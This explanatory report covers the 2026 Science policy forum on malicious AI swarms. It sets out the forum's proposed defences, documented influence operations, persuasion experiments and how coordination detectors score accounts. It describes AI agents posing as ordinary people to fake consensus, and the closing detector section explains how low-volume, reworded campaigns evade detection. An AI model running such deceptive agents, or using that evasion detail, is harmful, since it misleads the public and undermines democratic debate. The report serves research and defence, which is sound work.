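# Defences against AI swarms proposed in the January 2026 Science policy forum

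## What did the Science authors propose, and against what?

An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, effort to change what a public believes or does. On social media, operators have mostly used accounts that pretend to be independent but act together, known as coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Until recently, people had to write the posts and manage the accounts themselves, or use bots, simple programs that repeated a script. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the posts, and software agents built on them can also plan, remember earlier exchanges and act with little supervision.

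Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that operators could combine thousands of AI agents into "swarms" that pass for ordinary people and fake public agreement. *Science* published the article on 22 January 2026. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, and Jonas R. Kunst, of BI Norwegian Business School, led the 22 authors. Most of the others are computer scientists, psychologists and network researchers, but they also include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, and Audrey Tang of Taiwan's foreign ministry.

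The four-page article is a Policy Forum, a format that *Science* keeps for policy analysis and in which authors may give opinions. The authors ran no experiment and tested none of the defences they recommend, so evidence for or against those defences has to come from elsewhere. They draw on earlier studies for what AI can already do, but the harms to democracy are a forecast, which they describe as "conditional claims that may materialize". *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a release from co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown's university, UBC, says that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical".

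### What counts as a swarm

Schroeder and colleagues give a definition in five parts. A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that

1. keep lasting identities and remember past exchanges;
2. work toward a shared goal while varying their tone and content;
3. adjust in real time to likes and shares, to signals from the platform and to people's replies;
4. need very little human oversight; and
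5. can operate on more than one platform.

Suppose a city will soon vote on a new tram line, and a contractor wants to defeat the plan with 500 fake accounts. If the contractor uses an older method, the copy-paste botnet, all 500 accounts post "The tram will bankrupt this city. Vote no!" within the same ten minutes, then like and share one another's posts. Most of the accounts are a week old and have never posted about anything else. A moderator who finds one of them can find the rest by searching for the text of its post.

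With an AI swarm, the contractor chooses the goal and the software does nearly everything else. One account, for example, has spent eight months in a parents' group, asking about school places and recommending a dentist. Another follows the local football club, and a third claims to run a bakery. Each has real followers by the time the campaign starts. The parent then complains about roadworks outside the school, the football fan about parking at the stadium, and the baker about takings lost the last time the street closed. No two posts share a sentence. When the school posts draw more replies than the others, agents in other groups start posting about children's safety too, and the theme soon appears on a second platform.

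The main difference between a swarm and a botnet that writes more fluently is that a swarm can adjust, as it did halfway through that story. Marketers call the method A/B testing. They show different versions of a message to different people and keep whichever does best. Schroeder said in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that swarms "probe audiences with many variants, measure responses, and amplify the winners". He and his co-authors think that a swarm with enough feedback could run millions of these tests, far faster than any human team.

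Variety also helps a swarm to hide. Coordination detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so they easily catch the botnet, whose 500 accounts post the same sentence within ten minutes. Local slang, realistic profile pictures and irregular posting hours remove much of that similarity.

Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed group that ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, as their example of the older kind of operation. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The authors treat this as an example of the limits of human labour, which made the work costly and slow to improve. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so a null result on opinions does not prove that it failed. The comparison is useful, but it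 assumes, without a test, that human labour limited the operation's effect. Perhaps the operation achieved little because people were hard to persuade. If so, cheaper and faster messages would help the next operator less than the authors imply.

### The harm: a crowd that does not exist

The authors see the central danger as synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. It works because people treat the views of those around them as evidence, which is often sensible. If 500 residents had each thought about the tram and decided against it, their agreement would be useful evidence for an undecided neighbour. The contractor's 500 accounts provide only as much information as one opinion, but the neighbour has no way of knowing that. Synthetic consensus also damages the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many pooled judgments to beat those of experts, which depends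 on people judging independently.

Fact-checking does not fix this, because an accurate post can still mislead readers about how many people share its view. Co-author Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics at Indiana University, made the related point in Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) that a persistent chorus can make radical ideas seem mainstream even after someone has debunked the individual claims.

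The article also describes how swarms could harass politicians or journalists out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous. They could discourage selected groups from voting, or spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions. They could also fill the web with invented chatter so that future language models learn from it, a tactic called "LLM grooming".

Exposing a swarm can itself do harm. People who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones, and a politician can then dismiss genuine critics as bots. For this reason, the authors think some operators might even welcome getting caught. They also expect that users and ranking algorithms, unsure whom to believe, may fall back on follower counts and fame, which would push ordinary people out of view. Any defence that wrongly flags real accounts would add to these harms.

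Schroeder and colleagues do not present the effects of AI swarms as inevitable. They argue that platform design and advertising markets will shape these effects, and that a move toward smaller communities and accountable news outlets may soften some of them.

### The list of proposals

Most of the defences concern who is speaking and whether accounts act together, rather than whether a post is true. In the tram case, a detector would estimate whether the parent, the football fan and the baker are independent of one another, without assessing the cost of the line. The authors prefer this approach because it means platforms and governments don't have to act as a central judge of truth.

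| Proposal | What the authors ask for |
|---|---|
| Always-on detection with public audits | Platforms continuously scan live traffic for coordination that is statistically unlikely among independent users. Regulators could require this, with audits and transparency rules to prevent misuse. |
| AI shields | Platforms offer an optional tool that labels posts with high swarm-likelihood scores, briefly explains their provenance (the evidence of where they come from), and lets users down-rank or hide them. Scoring happens locally, to protect privacy. |
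| Simulation | Researchers place AI agents in an artificial copy of a social network, study how test swarms behave, and use the traces to recalibrate detectors. |
| Defensive agents | AI agents answer manipulation with accurate information. Every message carries an overt label and a watermark, a mark that identifies its source, and independent overseers supervise the work. |
| Stronger provenance | Governments encourage passkeys (device-held logins that replace passwords), cryptographic attestations (digitally signed statements about an account) and shared reputation standards. Safeguards could include verified-yet-anonymous posting, periodic re-verification and symbolic subscription fees. |
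| AI Influence Observatory | Academic groups, NGOs and multilateral institutions form a network that standardises evidence on swarms and publishes verified incident reports. |
| Commercial levers | Policies disrupt the market in paid manipulation. Platforms pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, discount fake engagement in ranking and revenue-sharing, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. |
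| Disclosure of flagged accounts | Companies promptly disclose when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and provide a way to deal with false positives, meaning genuine accounts wrongly flagged. |
| Researcher access | Platforms give independent researchers meaningful access to data while protecting users' privacy. |
| Prebunking | Campaigns warn people about manipulation techniques before they meet them. The authors want a comparable "immunization" for AI models. |
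| Persuasion stress-tests | Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, submit those models to standardised tests of persuasive power. |
| Platform design and research funding | Platforms adopt designs that put users' well-being above viral engagement. Governments and technology firms support AI-safety research and independent measurement of misuse. |

The authors have more confidence in some of the listed defences than in others. They call detection the first line of defence and describe stronger provenance as among the most promising ways to raise the cost of mass manipulation. But they call proof-of-human, their term for a credential showing that a real person holds an account, "no panacea", because millions of people online lack identity documents and hijackers can take over verified accounts.

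They warn most strongly about defensive agents, which they call "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure" because a government could use them to suppress dissent or promote incumbents. The article is unclear about when these agents should act. The authors first allow them to send messages before a campaign takes hold, but a few lines later restrict them to cases where someone has detected and verified manipulation.

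Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures by platforms will be enough. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users cannot punish a platform by leaving it over sophisticated bots they fail to spot. They also distrust badly designed mandates, which a government could enforce selectively against platforms it dislikes. They propose commercial pressure, such as removing a non-compliant platform from app stores or advertising markets. Someone would still have to decide which platforms do not comply, so the risk of political misuse remains.

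They write that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. Technology companies may also hold back for fear of offending powerful politicians.

### What would count as success

The authors describe defence as a lasting arms race between detection and evasion. Their aim for technical defences is "not foolproof prevention but to raise the stakes for attackers". They want attacks to require more resources and more complicated planning, and discovery to be more likely and to have worse consequences for the operator.

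By that measure, a defence could work against the tram contractor even if it missed some of the 500 fake residents' accounts. If each account needed its own credential and months of careful upkeep, and if discovering a few put the others at risk, the contractor might settle for 50 accounts or give up.

This standard is reasonable for a problem with no complete solution, but it is hard to apply as written. The policy forum says that manipulation services sell at "remarkably low costs" but gives no price at which buyers would stop buying. That price surely varies, since a foreign government trying to influence an election can absorb losses that would ruin a seller of fake followers.

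Schroeder had a more ambitious goal in BI Norwegian Business School's *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), a press release issued the day after the *Science* article was published. The goal was to make manipulation so costly and vulnerable that coordinated campaigns "quickly collapse and are no longer profitable". Nothing in the *Science* article supports a prediction of quick collapse.

### Which posts would carry a label

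The *Science* article does not call for a label or watermark on everything that AI produces, although some summaries credit it with that demand. The press release from BI Norwegian Business School lists "strengthening the labeling of what is AI and what is authentic" as a recommended measure. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), in a digest of the *Guardian*'s coverage, went further and reported a call for "mandatory content watermarking".

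The *Science* policy forum proposes labels in two places. AI shields would label posts that score highly for likely swarm activity, and defensive agents would label and watermark their own messages. The duty to disclose flagged accounts also depends on coordinated behaviour. Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a release from another co-author's institution, follows the text more closely in its summary of defences. It covers coordination, simulation, verification, the observatory and incentives, and includes no general AI label.

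Menczer, one of the 22 authors, wants broader labelling. In an essay in Stuff, he gave his own view that AI companies and social media platforms should watermark AI-generated content more aggressively, and should recognise and label it.

The distinction matters to ordinary users, such as a tram supporter who speaks the local language poorly and uses a chatbot to polish her post. A general rule would label her post as AI-generated, but it should not get a swarm label, barring a detector mistake, because she is one person giving her own view. The authors have such people in mind when they write that openly disclosed AI tools might help more citizens take part in public life.

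### How the proposals changed between 2025 and 2026

Part of the confusion may come from an earlier version of the paper. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2025 preprint by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, sorted its defences into three groups: measures for platforms, safeguards for AI models, and international oversight. The abstract listed watermarking as a safeguard for models, alongside persuasion tests and passkeys, but the detailed discussion covered watermarks only for messages from defensive agents. The *Science* version keeps the watermarks on defensive messages but does not list watermarking among its main safeguards for models.

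The observatory changed more between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, it was a UN-backed body governed by a board of rotating delegates from member states, along with independent technologists, data engineers and civil society watchdogs. It would issue rapid advisories that ranked incidents by projected civic harm and by confidence about where they came from. The version published in January 2026 replaced this central institution with a distributed network of research groups, NGOs and multilateral bodies, and made a formal multilateral investigation an option for severe cross-border incidents.

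The preprint called for companies to disclose within 24 hours whether "entities interacting with users are human or automated", which would require them to establish what every account is, including the harmless ones. The *Science* authors instead ask companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for signs of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A company would then be reporting a suspicion it already holds, with no fixed deadline and with a process for handling mistakes.

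The *Science* article also gives less detail on persuasion tests than the preprint, which said that frontier models must undergo them and that developers should publish the scores before release. The article mentions the tests only in a clause of its closing paragraph and doesn't call for publishing the scores.

The published article expands other parts of the proposal. In 2025, Schroeder and colleagues wrote only one sentence about the commercial market in manipulation, calling its regulation a key priority. The article adds the rules on revenue and ranking, the audited bot figures, the threat of removal from app stores, and access for independent researchers. It also adds a definition of success as raising attackers' costs.

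The warnings about government are much sharper in *Science* than in the preprint. In the preprint, the authors already asked for democratic mandates, audits and human oversight, but they recommended defensive agents with some enthusiasm and suggested that these spread "pro-democratic counter-narratives". In *Science*, they dropped that phrase and called state-sanctioned tools for intervening in speech "inherently political and risky". They also acknowledged that swarms could corrupt the feedback from AI shields by falsely reporting legitimate opponents, which they had not mentioned in the preprint.

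### Five priorities for a wider audience

In January 2026, three of the Science authors, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, summarised the programme for general readers in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*. They argued that societies "cannot ban our way out" of the threat but can change the economics of manipulation. They named five priorities, which do not include AI shields, defensive agents or prebunking.

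The Science authors want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination that is unlikely to arise by chance, instead of relying on occasional mass takedowns, which tend to come after a campaign has done its damage. Since AI can write a new text for every post, they propose examining how narratives move through a network. A thousand accounts may use different words and still shift their themes together in a way that independent people rarely would.

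Their second priority is simulation, which they compare to a fire drill. Researchers would build a synthetic social network, release test swarms inside it and repair the safeguards that fail.

Marcus and colleagues go further than the *Science* authors on identity. They suggest that "high-reach interactions" require a digital credential proving that its holder is a unique human without revealing who they are. One operator would then struggle to run ten thousand accounts in secret. The *Science* authors discuss incentives for stronger provenance but propose no such requirement.

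The essay is also firmer on data access, calling for legislation that guarantees vetted academic and civil society researchers free access to platform data, with privacy protections. The article asks policy-makers to encourage access and offer incentives "where appropriate".

Their last priority is the AI Influence Observatory, a network of independent academic groups and NGOs. They do not want it to become a government-run "Ministry of Truth", so it would have no power to police content or settle who is right. Its members would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports when what looks like public opinion turns out to come from a coordinated swarm.

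## Are AI swarms already at work, and do they change minds?

Every defence proposed in the *Science* policy forum has drawbacks. Coordination detectors will flag some genuine accounts, identity checks burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and a government could use defensive agents for propaganda. Whether the defences are worth these drawbacks depends partly on whether anyone is running swarms now, and on how far a swarm could change what people think.

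In October 2026, Schroeder and Kunst wrote about swarms again with new co-authors in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper about risks in Africa (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). They write that there is "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They call such swarms "primarily experimental", although the components are advancing quickly and getting cheaper.

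### From AI-written posts to swarms

Many of the operations that news reports call AI influence campaigns are simpler than swarms. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues sort these operations into four levels, which the tram contractor example from the previous section can illustrate.

1. **AI-assisted content.** People use a model to write, translate or vary their messages. The contractor's staff ask a chatbot for 200 complaints about the tram and post them.
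2. **Coordinated fake personas.** The accounts have different identities, but people still largely direct them. The staff invent the parent, the football fan and the baker, and decide what each will complain about.
3. **Adaptive campaigns.** AI agents watch how people react, then change their messages or targets with less supervision. The agents notice that posts about the school do best and spread that theme themselves.
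4. **Goal-revising swarms.** The agents also change their intermediate aims. They might stop attacking the tram and start discrediting the official in charge of it. The authors treat this level as speculative.

The *Science* article's definition of a swarm begins at about the adaptive level. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come first. In these, people would supply local knowledge, judgement and credible accounts, while AI would supply volume and translation. Some posts would then come from real people, such as influencers who pick an AI-written message and publish it under their own names.

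### What investigators have caught

Researchers know the fox8 botnet in unusual detail because its operator was careless. ChatGPT often refused requests with a stock phrase identifying itself as an AI language model, and the fox8 software posted some of these refusals on Twitter (now X). In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three dubious websites, and by searching for those links they found 1,140 accounts.

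The fox8 accounts posted stolen selfies, replied to one another and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. ChatGPT wrote text for them, but Yang and Menczer think preset rules decided when an account would post, reply or retweet. If so, the personas were run centrally and the AI only supplied text. The accounts averaged 74 followers, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's views or sold anything.

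In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced the search of 968 X accounts used in a Russian state operation. According to the court documents, a deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT led development of the operation's software. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later created an organisation to spread disinformation through the accounts, with the Kremlin's approval and money. One account, purportedly run by a Minneapolis resident, posted a video of President Putin calling parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania "gifts" from Russian forces.

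The software had little of a swarm's independence. According to the FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, operators chose a type of persona and the software filled in details such as location and political views. Operators then assigned the persona automated actions, such as liking or sharing posts. The software could answer direct messages but generally did not, because a conversation would require real-time replies. An adaptive swarm would benefit from those conversations because it learns from them. Neither the Justice Department nor the FBI estimated how many people the accounts reached or persuaded.

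The nearest thing to public evidence of an adaptive system comes from the internal papers of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Goldstein and Benson, two Vanderbilt University researchers, published the papers as *The GoLaxy Documents*. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, they wrote that the company had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and that AI-driven propaganda was now "operational". They described humanlike bot networks and psychological profiles of individual targets. According to a *New York Times* report that the AI Incident Database reposted, they also wrote that the company's content "adapts in real-time and avoids detection".

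If that description is accurate, GoLaxy has built much of the threat described in the *Science* policy forum. But the *Times* reporters wrote that the company "privately claims" these abilities, and a company selling influence has reason to exaggerate. In its announcement of the nearly 400 pages, Vanderbilt University (2025) wrote that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" its campaigns. Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the Chinese government directly controls the firm, although a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it.

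Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, later found that GoLaxy had compiled a database of Taiwanese political figures, including President William Lai (Taipei Times, 2026). The database is good evidence of preparation for targeted campaigns, but it does not establish that AI agents ran accounts without supervision or that the campaigns changed opinion in Taiwan.

AI companies can also study these operations by inspecting what operators ask their models to do. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in 2024, described five. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) recounts that none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

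More recent reports also describe AI mainly as a production tool. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on operators who used AI to produce content quickly and in many languages. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, cautions that such examples do not show how well the influence worked. An AI company can read an operator's instructions but usually cannot see what readers of the content believed.

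### The November 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections gave foreign and domestic operators a strong reason to use whatever tools they had. Three weeks before the vote, Drozdiak (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that all three countries were active online and that Russia was the most aggressive. Foreign operators had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns, but it was unclear whether they were using those planning methods against the midterms.

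The most visible foreign operation relied on a single video. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a probably AI-generated clip that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. By the next morning, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation. Independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a group with ties to Russia. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026).

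The 1,140 fox8 accounts had about 84,000 followers in total, counting people more than once if they followed several accounts. One shocking video got roughly ten times that many viewers in a day without a swarm. Nobody has shown how many of those viewers believed it or voted differently.

Domestic groups also used fake accounts. Tadepalli cites the Midas Project, which found hundreds of sockpuppets (accounts run under false identities) arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. The accounts were coordinated, but this is not evidence that autonomous agents ran them or that they affected the election.

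### What experiments have measured

The main historical comparison is still the 2016 Russian operation on Twitter, which had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. An operation can fail like this because its messages reach too few people or because the people who see them ignore them. AI might help an operation overcome either problem, so it matters which one an experiment tests.

AI systems can persuade people who are already listening. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems changed minds more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans could choose their issues and prepare. In a test with real money, AI was almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations for Save the Children.

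The reason for that advantage makes the result harder to apply to swarms. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage largely to how quickly the AI supplied large amounts of information. When they limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. An AI account posing as a parent in a neighbourhood group also has to write at human length, because a dozen well-sourced paragraphs about tram finances would look odd there.

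Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave everyone access to a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

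The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into a debate. The covert chatbot also had to wait for its subject to come up, so its small effect may reflect few opportunities as well as weak influence.

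None of this measures synthetic consensus. In both chatbot experiments, a person talked with one AI system, which changed the arguments that person heard, whereas a swarm would change how many other people seem to agree. A resident who finds every argument against the tram unconvincing may still drop her support, or stop voicing it, if all her neighbours appear to oppose it. The 2016 operation came closer, since its accounts posed as ordinary Americans, but most Twitter users saw little of its content and were unlikely to mistake it for the majority view.

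A direct test would place volunteers in online communities with different shares of fake members, then ask the volunteers what they think and what they believe most members think. The fake members could change opinions more than a covert chatbot does, because people learn from their peers, or less, because people skim past strangers' comments. The *Science* policy forum predicts that peers will matter more than evidence, but it cites no experiment in which AI accounts posing as peers changed opinions in a real community.

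### Is the fear exaggerated?

Tadepalli, writing two weeks after the midterms, when there was an election to check against, argues that persuasion studies leave out the difficulty of getting people's attention. Participants have already volunteered theirs, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. They then have long, fact-filled conversations with an AI that they trust by default. Outside the laboratory, an AI system, like a canvasser, has to get voters to listen before it can persuade them, however good its arguments are.

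On this account, voters' attention has always been the scarce resource in politics. They already ignore most of the political messages they receive, so producing more of them cheaply achieves little. Every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use persuasive AI, and if it worked outside experiments, at least one of them should have results that show it.

Tadepalli's best evidence comes from a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher, argues more cautiously in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that AI's persuasive ability is real, but turning it into influence in the world may be harder.

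The election results are weaker evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90 per cent of the spending, lost heavily. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing produced by AI should have favoured Republicans. But these advertisements were not swarms, and many things besides AI affect votes and polling errors. A four-point polling error could easily hide an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found.

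The *Science* article appeared ten months before Tadepalli's essay, but it contains an answer to it. A swarm's agents may have been members of a community for months, so they need not approach it as strangers. The fake parent who recommended a dentist already has the group's attention when the tram comes up. AI agents would also avoid the limits of human labour that Schroeder and colleagues see in the 2016 operation. Some of the harms they fear, such as abuse that drives a journalist offline, don't depend on persuading anyone.

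Swarms could also influence politics without changing the public's mind, and persuasion studies would miss this. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, which limits a swarm's direct reach. But those users include many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda, and they may mistake what they see online for public opinion. In the tram case, the contractor would win if a councillor read 500 angry posts and withdrew the plan, even if no resident had changed their mind.

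This reply shows that the sceptics have measured the wrong thing, but the *Science* policy forum only describes a plausible mechanism and does not measure the size of its effect. For persuasion by argument, the sceptics currently have the better case.

### How much does a lack of evidence prove?

Investigators might fail to find swarms because none exist, or because they lack a good way to detect them. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", since other operators may not carelessly post a chatbot's refusals, as fox8's did. They also warned that Twitter's decision to end free data access for researchers might make it impossible to find similar botnets. Detectors also have weaknesses, which the next section covers.

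Other sources of information have gaps too. An AI company can report only on misuse of its own services, so its reports leave out operators who download a model and run it privately. Governments may also be sharing less information. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

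The lack of a confirmed case is more reassuring if investigators would probably catch a large swarm, but nobody knows the true detection rate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is running one. If investigators would catch such a swarm nine times out of ten, their failure to find one should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. If they would catch it only two times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent.

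Weak detection does not mean that swarms must be everywhere. The present evidence counts more strongly against swarms with huge effects than against small or experimental ones, because an operator can hide accounts more easily than a large change in public opinion, which would show up in polls even if its cause remained unknown.

Defences that work against centrally run personas are the easiest to justify now, because such personas are a documented problem and the defences would be useful even if autonomous swarms never arrive. Measures that burden every user, such as compulsory identity checks, need stronger evidence than the known operations provide. Better access to data and direct experiments on synthetic consensus would help to show whether those measures are justified.

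## Can a detector find a swarm whose accounts all write differently?

Reading a swarm's posts one at a time does little to expose it. According to *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), people recognise AI-written text with 50 to 52 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and coordinated influence becomes visible only across many accounts. A coordination detector therefore has to estimate how similar the accounts would be without coordination.

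### From a shared signal to a score

The *Science* policy forum cites *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) for the idea that coordination leaves statistical traces. Menczer worked on both papers. The 2020 paper assumes that genuine users act more or less independently, so it treats a "surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. Detectors built on this idea usually work in four steps.

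1. **Choose a signal.** The investigator guesses what the accounts might have in common, such as their wording, links, images, posting times or meaning. In the tram case, it might be the links that people share when they complain about the line.
2. **Link accounts that match more than chance predicts.** A match on something popular counts for little. Thousands of residents may share the local newspaper's tram story on the day it appears, but few would independently find the same obscure blog post.
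3. **Allow for volume.** An account that posts 100 times a day will match others by accident, so the detector divides the number of matches by a measure of how much the two accounts post.
4. **Score each account.** Accounts with several strong links get high scores, and groups of them form suspicious clusters. Someone then reads what the clusters have posted.

Pacheco and colleagues tried five signals on Twitter. Among accounts posting about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they found 315 that shared the same pictures, in separate clusters for and against the protesters. They also foresaw that an operator could paraphrase every message with a language model, which at the time meant GPT-2. To detect this, they ignored the wording and compared the order in which accounts used hashtags, reasoning that a reworded message would still carry the campaign's hashtags.

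The investigator also has to decide how close in time two actions must be to count as a match. Panayiotou et al. (2026), in *Setting the clock*, note that earlier studies used windows from seconds to weeks, with no consensus on the right one. A short window suits tightly orchestrated accounts, while a longer one can catch slower coordination but also picks up people who are only loosely organised or who happened to read the same news that day.

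### Why test behaviour rather than truth?

Schroeder and colleagues prefer to test behaviour so that no platform or government decides what is true. They add that professional fact-checkers have nevertheless proved remarkably accurate.

A rule that ignores opinions can still make more mistakes about some political groups than others. People who share a cause often read the same sources and repeat the same arguments, which makes them look less independent. Researchers would need to test whether this happens in practice.

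### Fake campaigns in real Telegram data

Researchers seldom know for certain which accounts on a platform belong to an operation, so they cannot tell how many a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, solved this by creating the campaigns themselves. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts between March and August 2025. They then added fake channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. (They also built a simulated version of the platform, which raises separate problems.)

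A Telegram channel is a one-way feed to subscribers, more like a small news outlet than a neighbour in a parents' group. Each fake channel imitated the style of a real one. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for it, based on that day's headlines, and usually four more that pushed the campaign's claim. The claims were fictional, such as a rumour that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys.

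The researchers tested 20 configurations and generated each one three times. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels, and its messages were identical, paraphrased, split between English and Russian, or rewritten in each channel's own voice. The configurations also varied in timing, whether messages carried a link, and whether the campaign ran in a calm fortnight or during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel.

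Five detectors then ranked the fake channels against up to 195 real ones. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.00, and random guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | What counts as a match | AUC when its cue is present | AUC otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same text within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
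| Shared link | The same web address within an hour | 1.00 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Timing | Posts in the same two-minute slots, more often than the channels' activity predicts | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Many of the same words and phrases within six hours | 1.00 for copied text | 0.63–0.98 for reworded text |
| Similar meaning | Nearly the same meaning within six hours | 1.00 at four campaign messages a day | 0.94 and 0.87 at one a day |

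Text, link and timing detectors each found the campaigns that contained the cue they were looking for, and did no better than chance on the rest. They are still worth running because many operators are careless, as those behind the fox8 botnet were. But if all three find nothing, that is almost no evidence against a campaign in which every account writes its own posts.

The meaning detector did much better. It used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar numbers even if one was in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that posted four messages per channel per day, whatever the wording, timing or language. At least 87 per cent of the channels at the top of its ranking were fake.

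In two configurations, each channel posted only one campaign message a day, making a vague claim with no distinctive names. The AUC was still fairly high, at 0.94 for paraphrased messages and 0.87 for messages in each channel's own voice. But precision, the share of flagged accounts that really belong to a campaign, fell to 0.10 and 0.03. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of one fake channel in the paraphrased campaign and usually none in the other.

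The two measures differ because real channels far outnumber fake ones. With an AUC of 0.94, a fake channel ranks above 94 per cent of the 195 real ones on average. That leaves about 12 real channels ranked above it, enough to fill the top ten.

### Why the quiet campaign disappears

The scoring formula helps to explain the result. For each pair of channels, Antonakaki and Ioannidis count the matching messages, *c*, and divide by the square root of the two channels' numbers of original posts multiplied together:

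*w* = *c* / √(*nᵢ* × *nⱼ*)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. Without the division, large news channels looked more suspicious than the fake ones, because outlets covering the same war inevitably publish many similar posts.

Suppose each campaign message matches exactly one message from each of the other fake channels, and the ten ordinary posts a day never match anything. The sums over 14 days are as follows.

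| | Four campaign messages a day | One campaign message a day |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per channel | 196 | 154 |
| Matches between two channels | 56 | 14 |
| Strength of one link | 56/196 = 0.29 | 14/154 = 0.09 |
| Score (five links) | about 1.4 | about 0.45 |

In the first week of July 2025, with no fake campaign in the data, the 100 real channels that the researchers examined for this comparison had a median score of 0.14 and a 90th percentile of 0.44. A score of 1.4 is about three times that 90th percentile. A score of 0.45 is roughly equal to it, so the quiet campaign scores about the same as the real channels that most resemble one another. Actual scores will differ from 1.4 and 0.45, because some messages match several others and some match none.

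The detector is still useful by the standard of the *Science* policy forum, because a ten-channel campaign that must post 10 messages a day instead of 40 to stay hidden loses three-quarters of its output. It is unknown whether the campaign's influence falls as much, since no experiment has measured how many voices it takes to create a false consensus.

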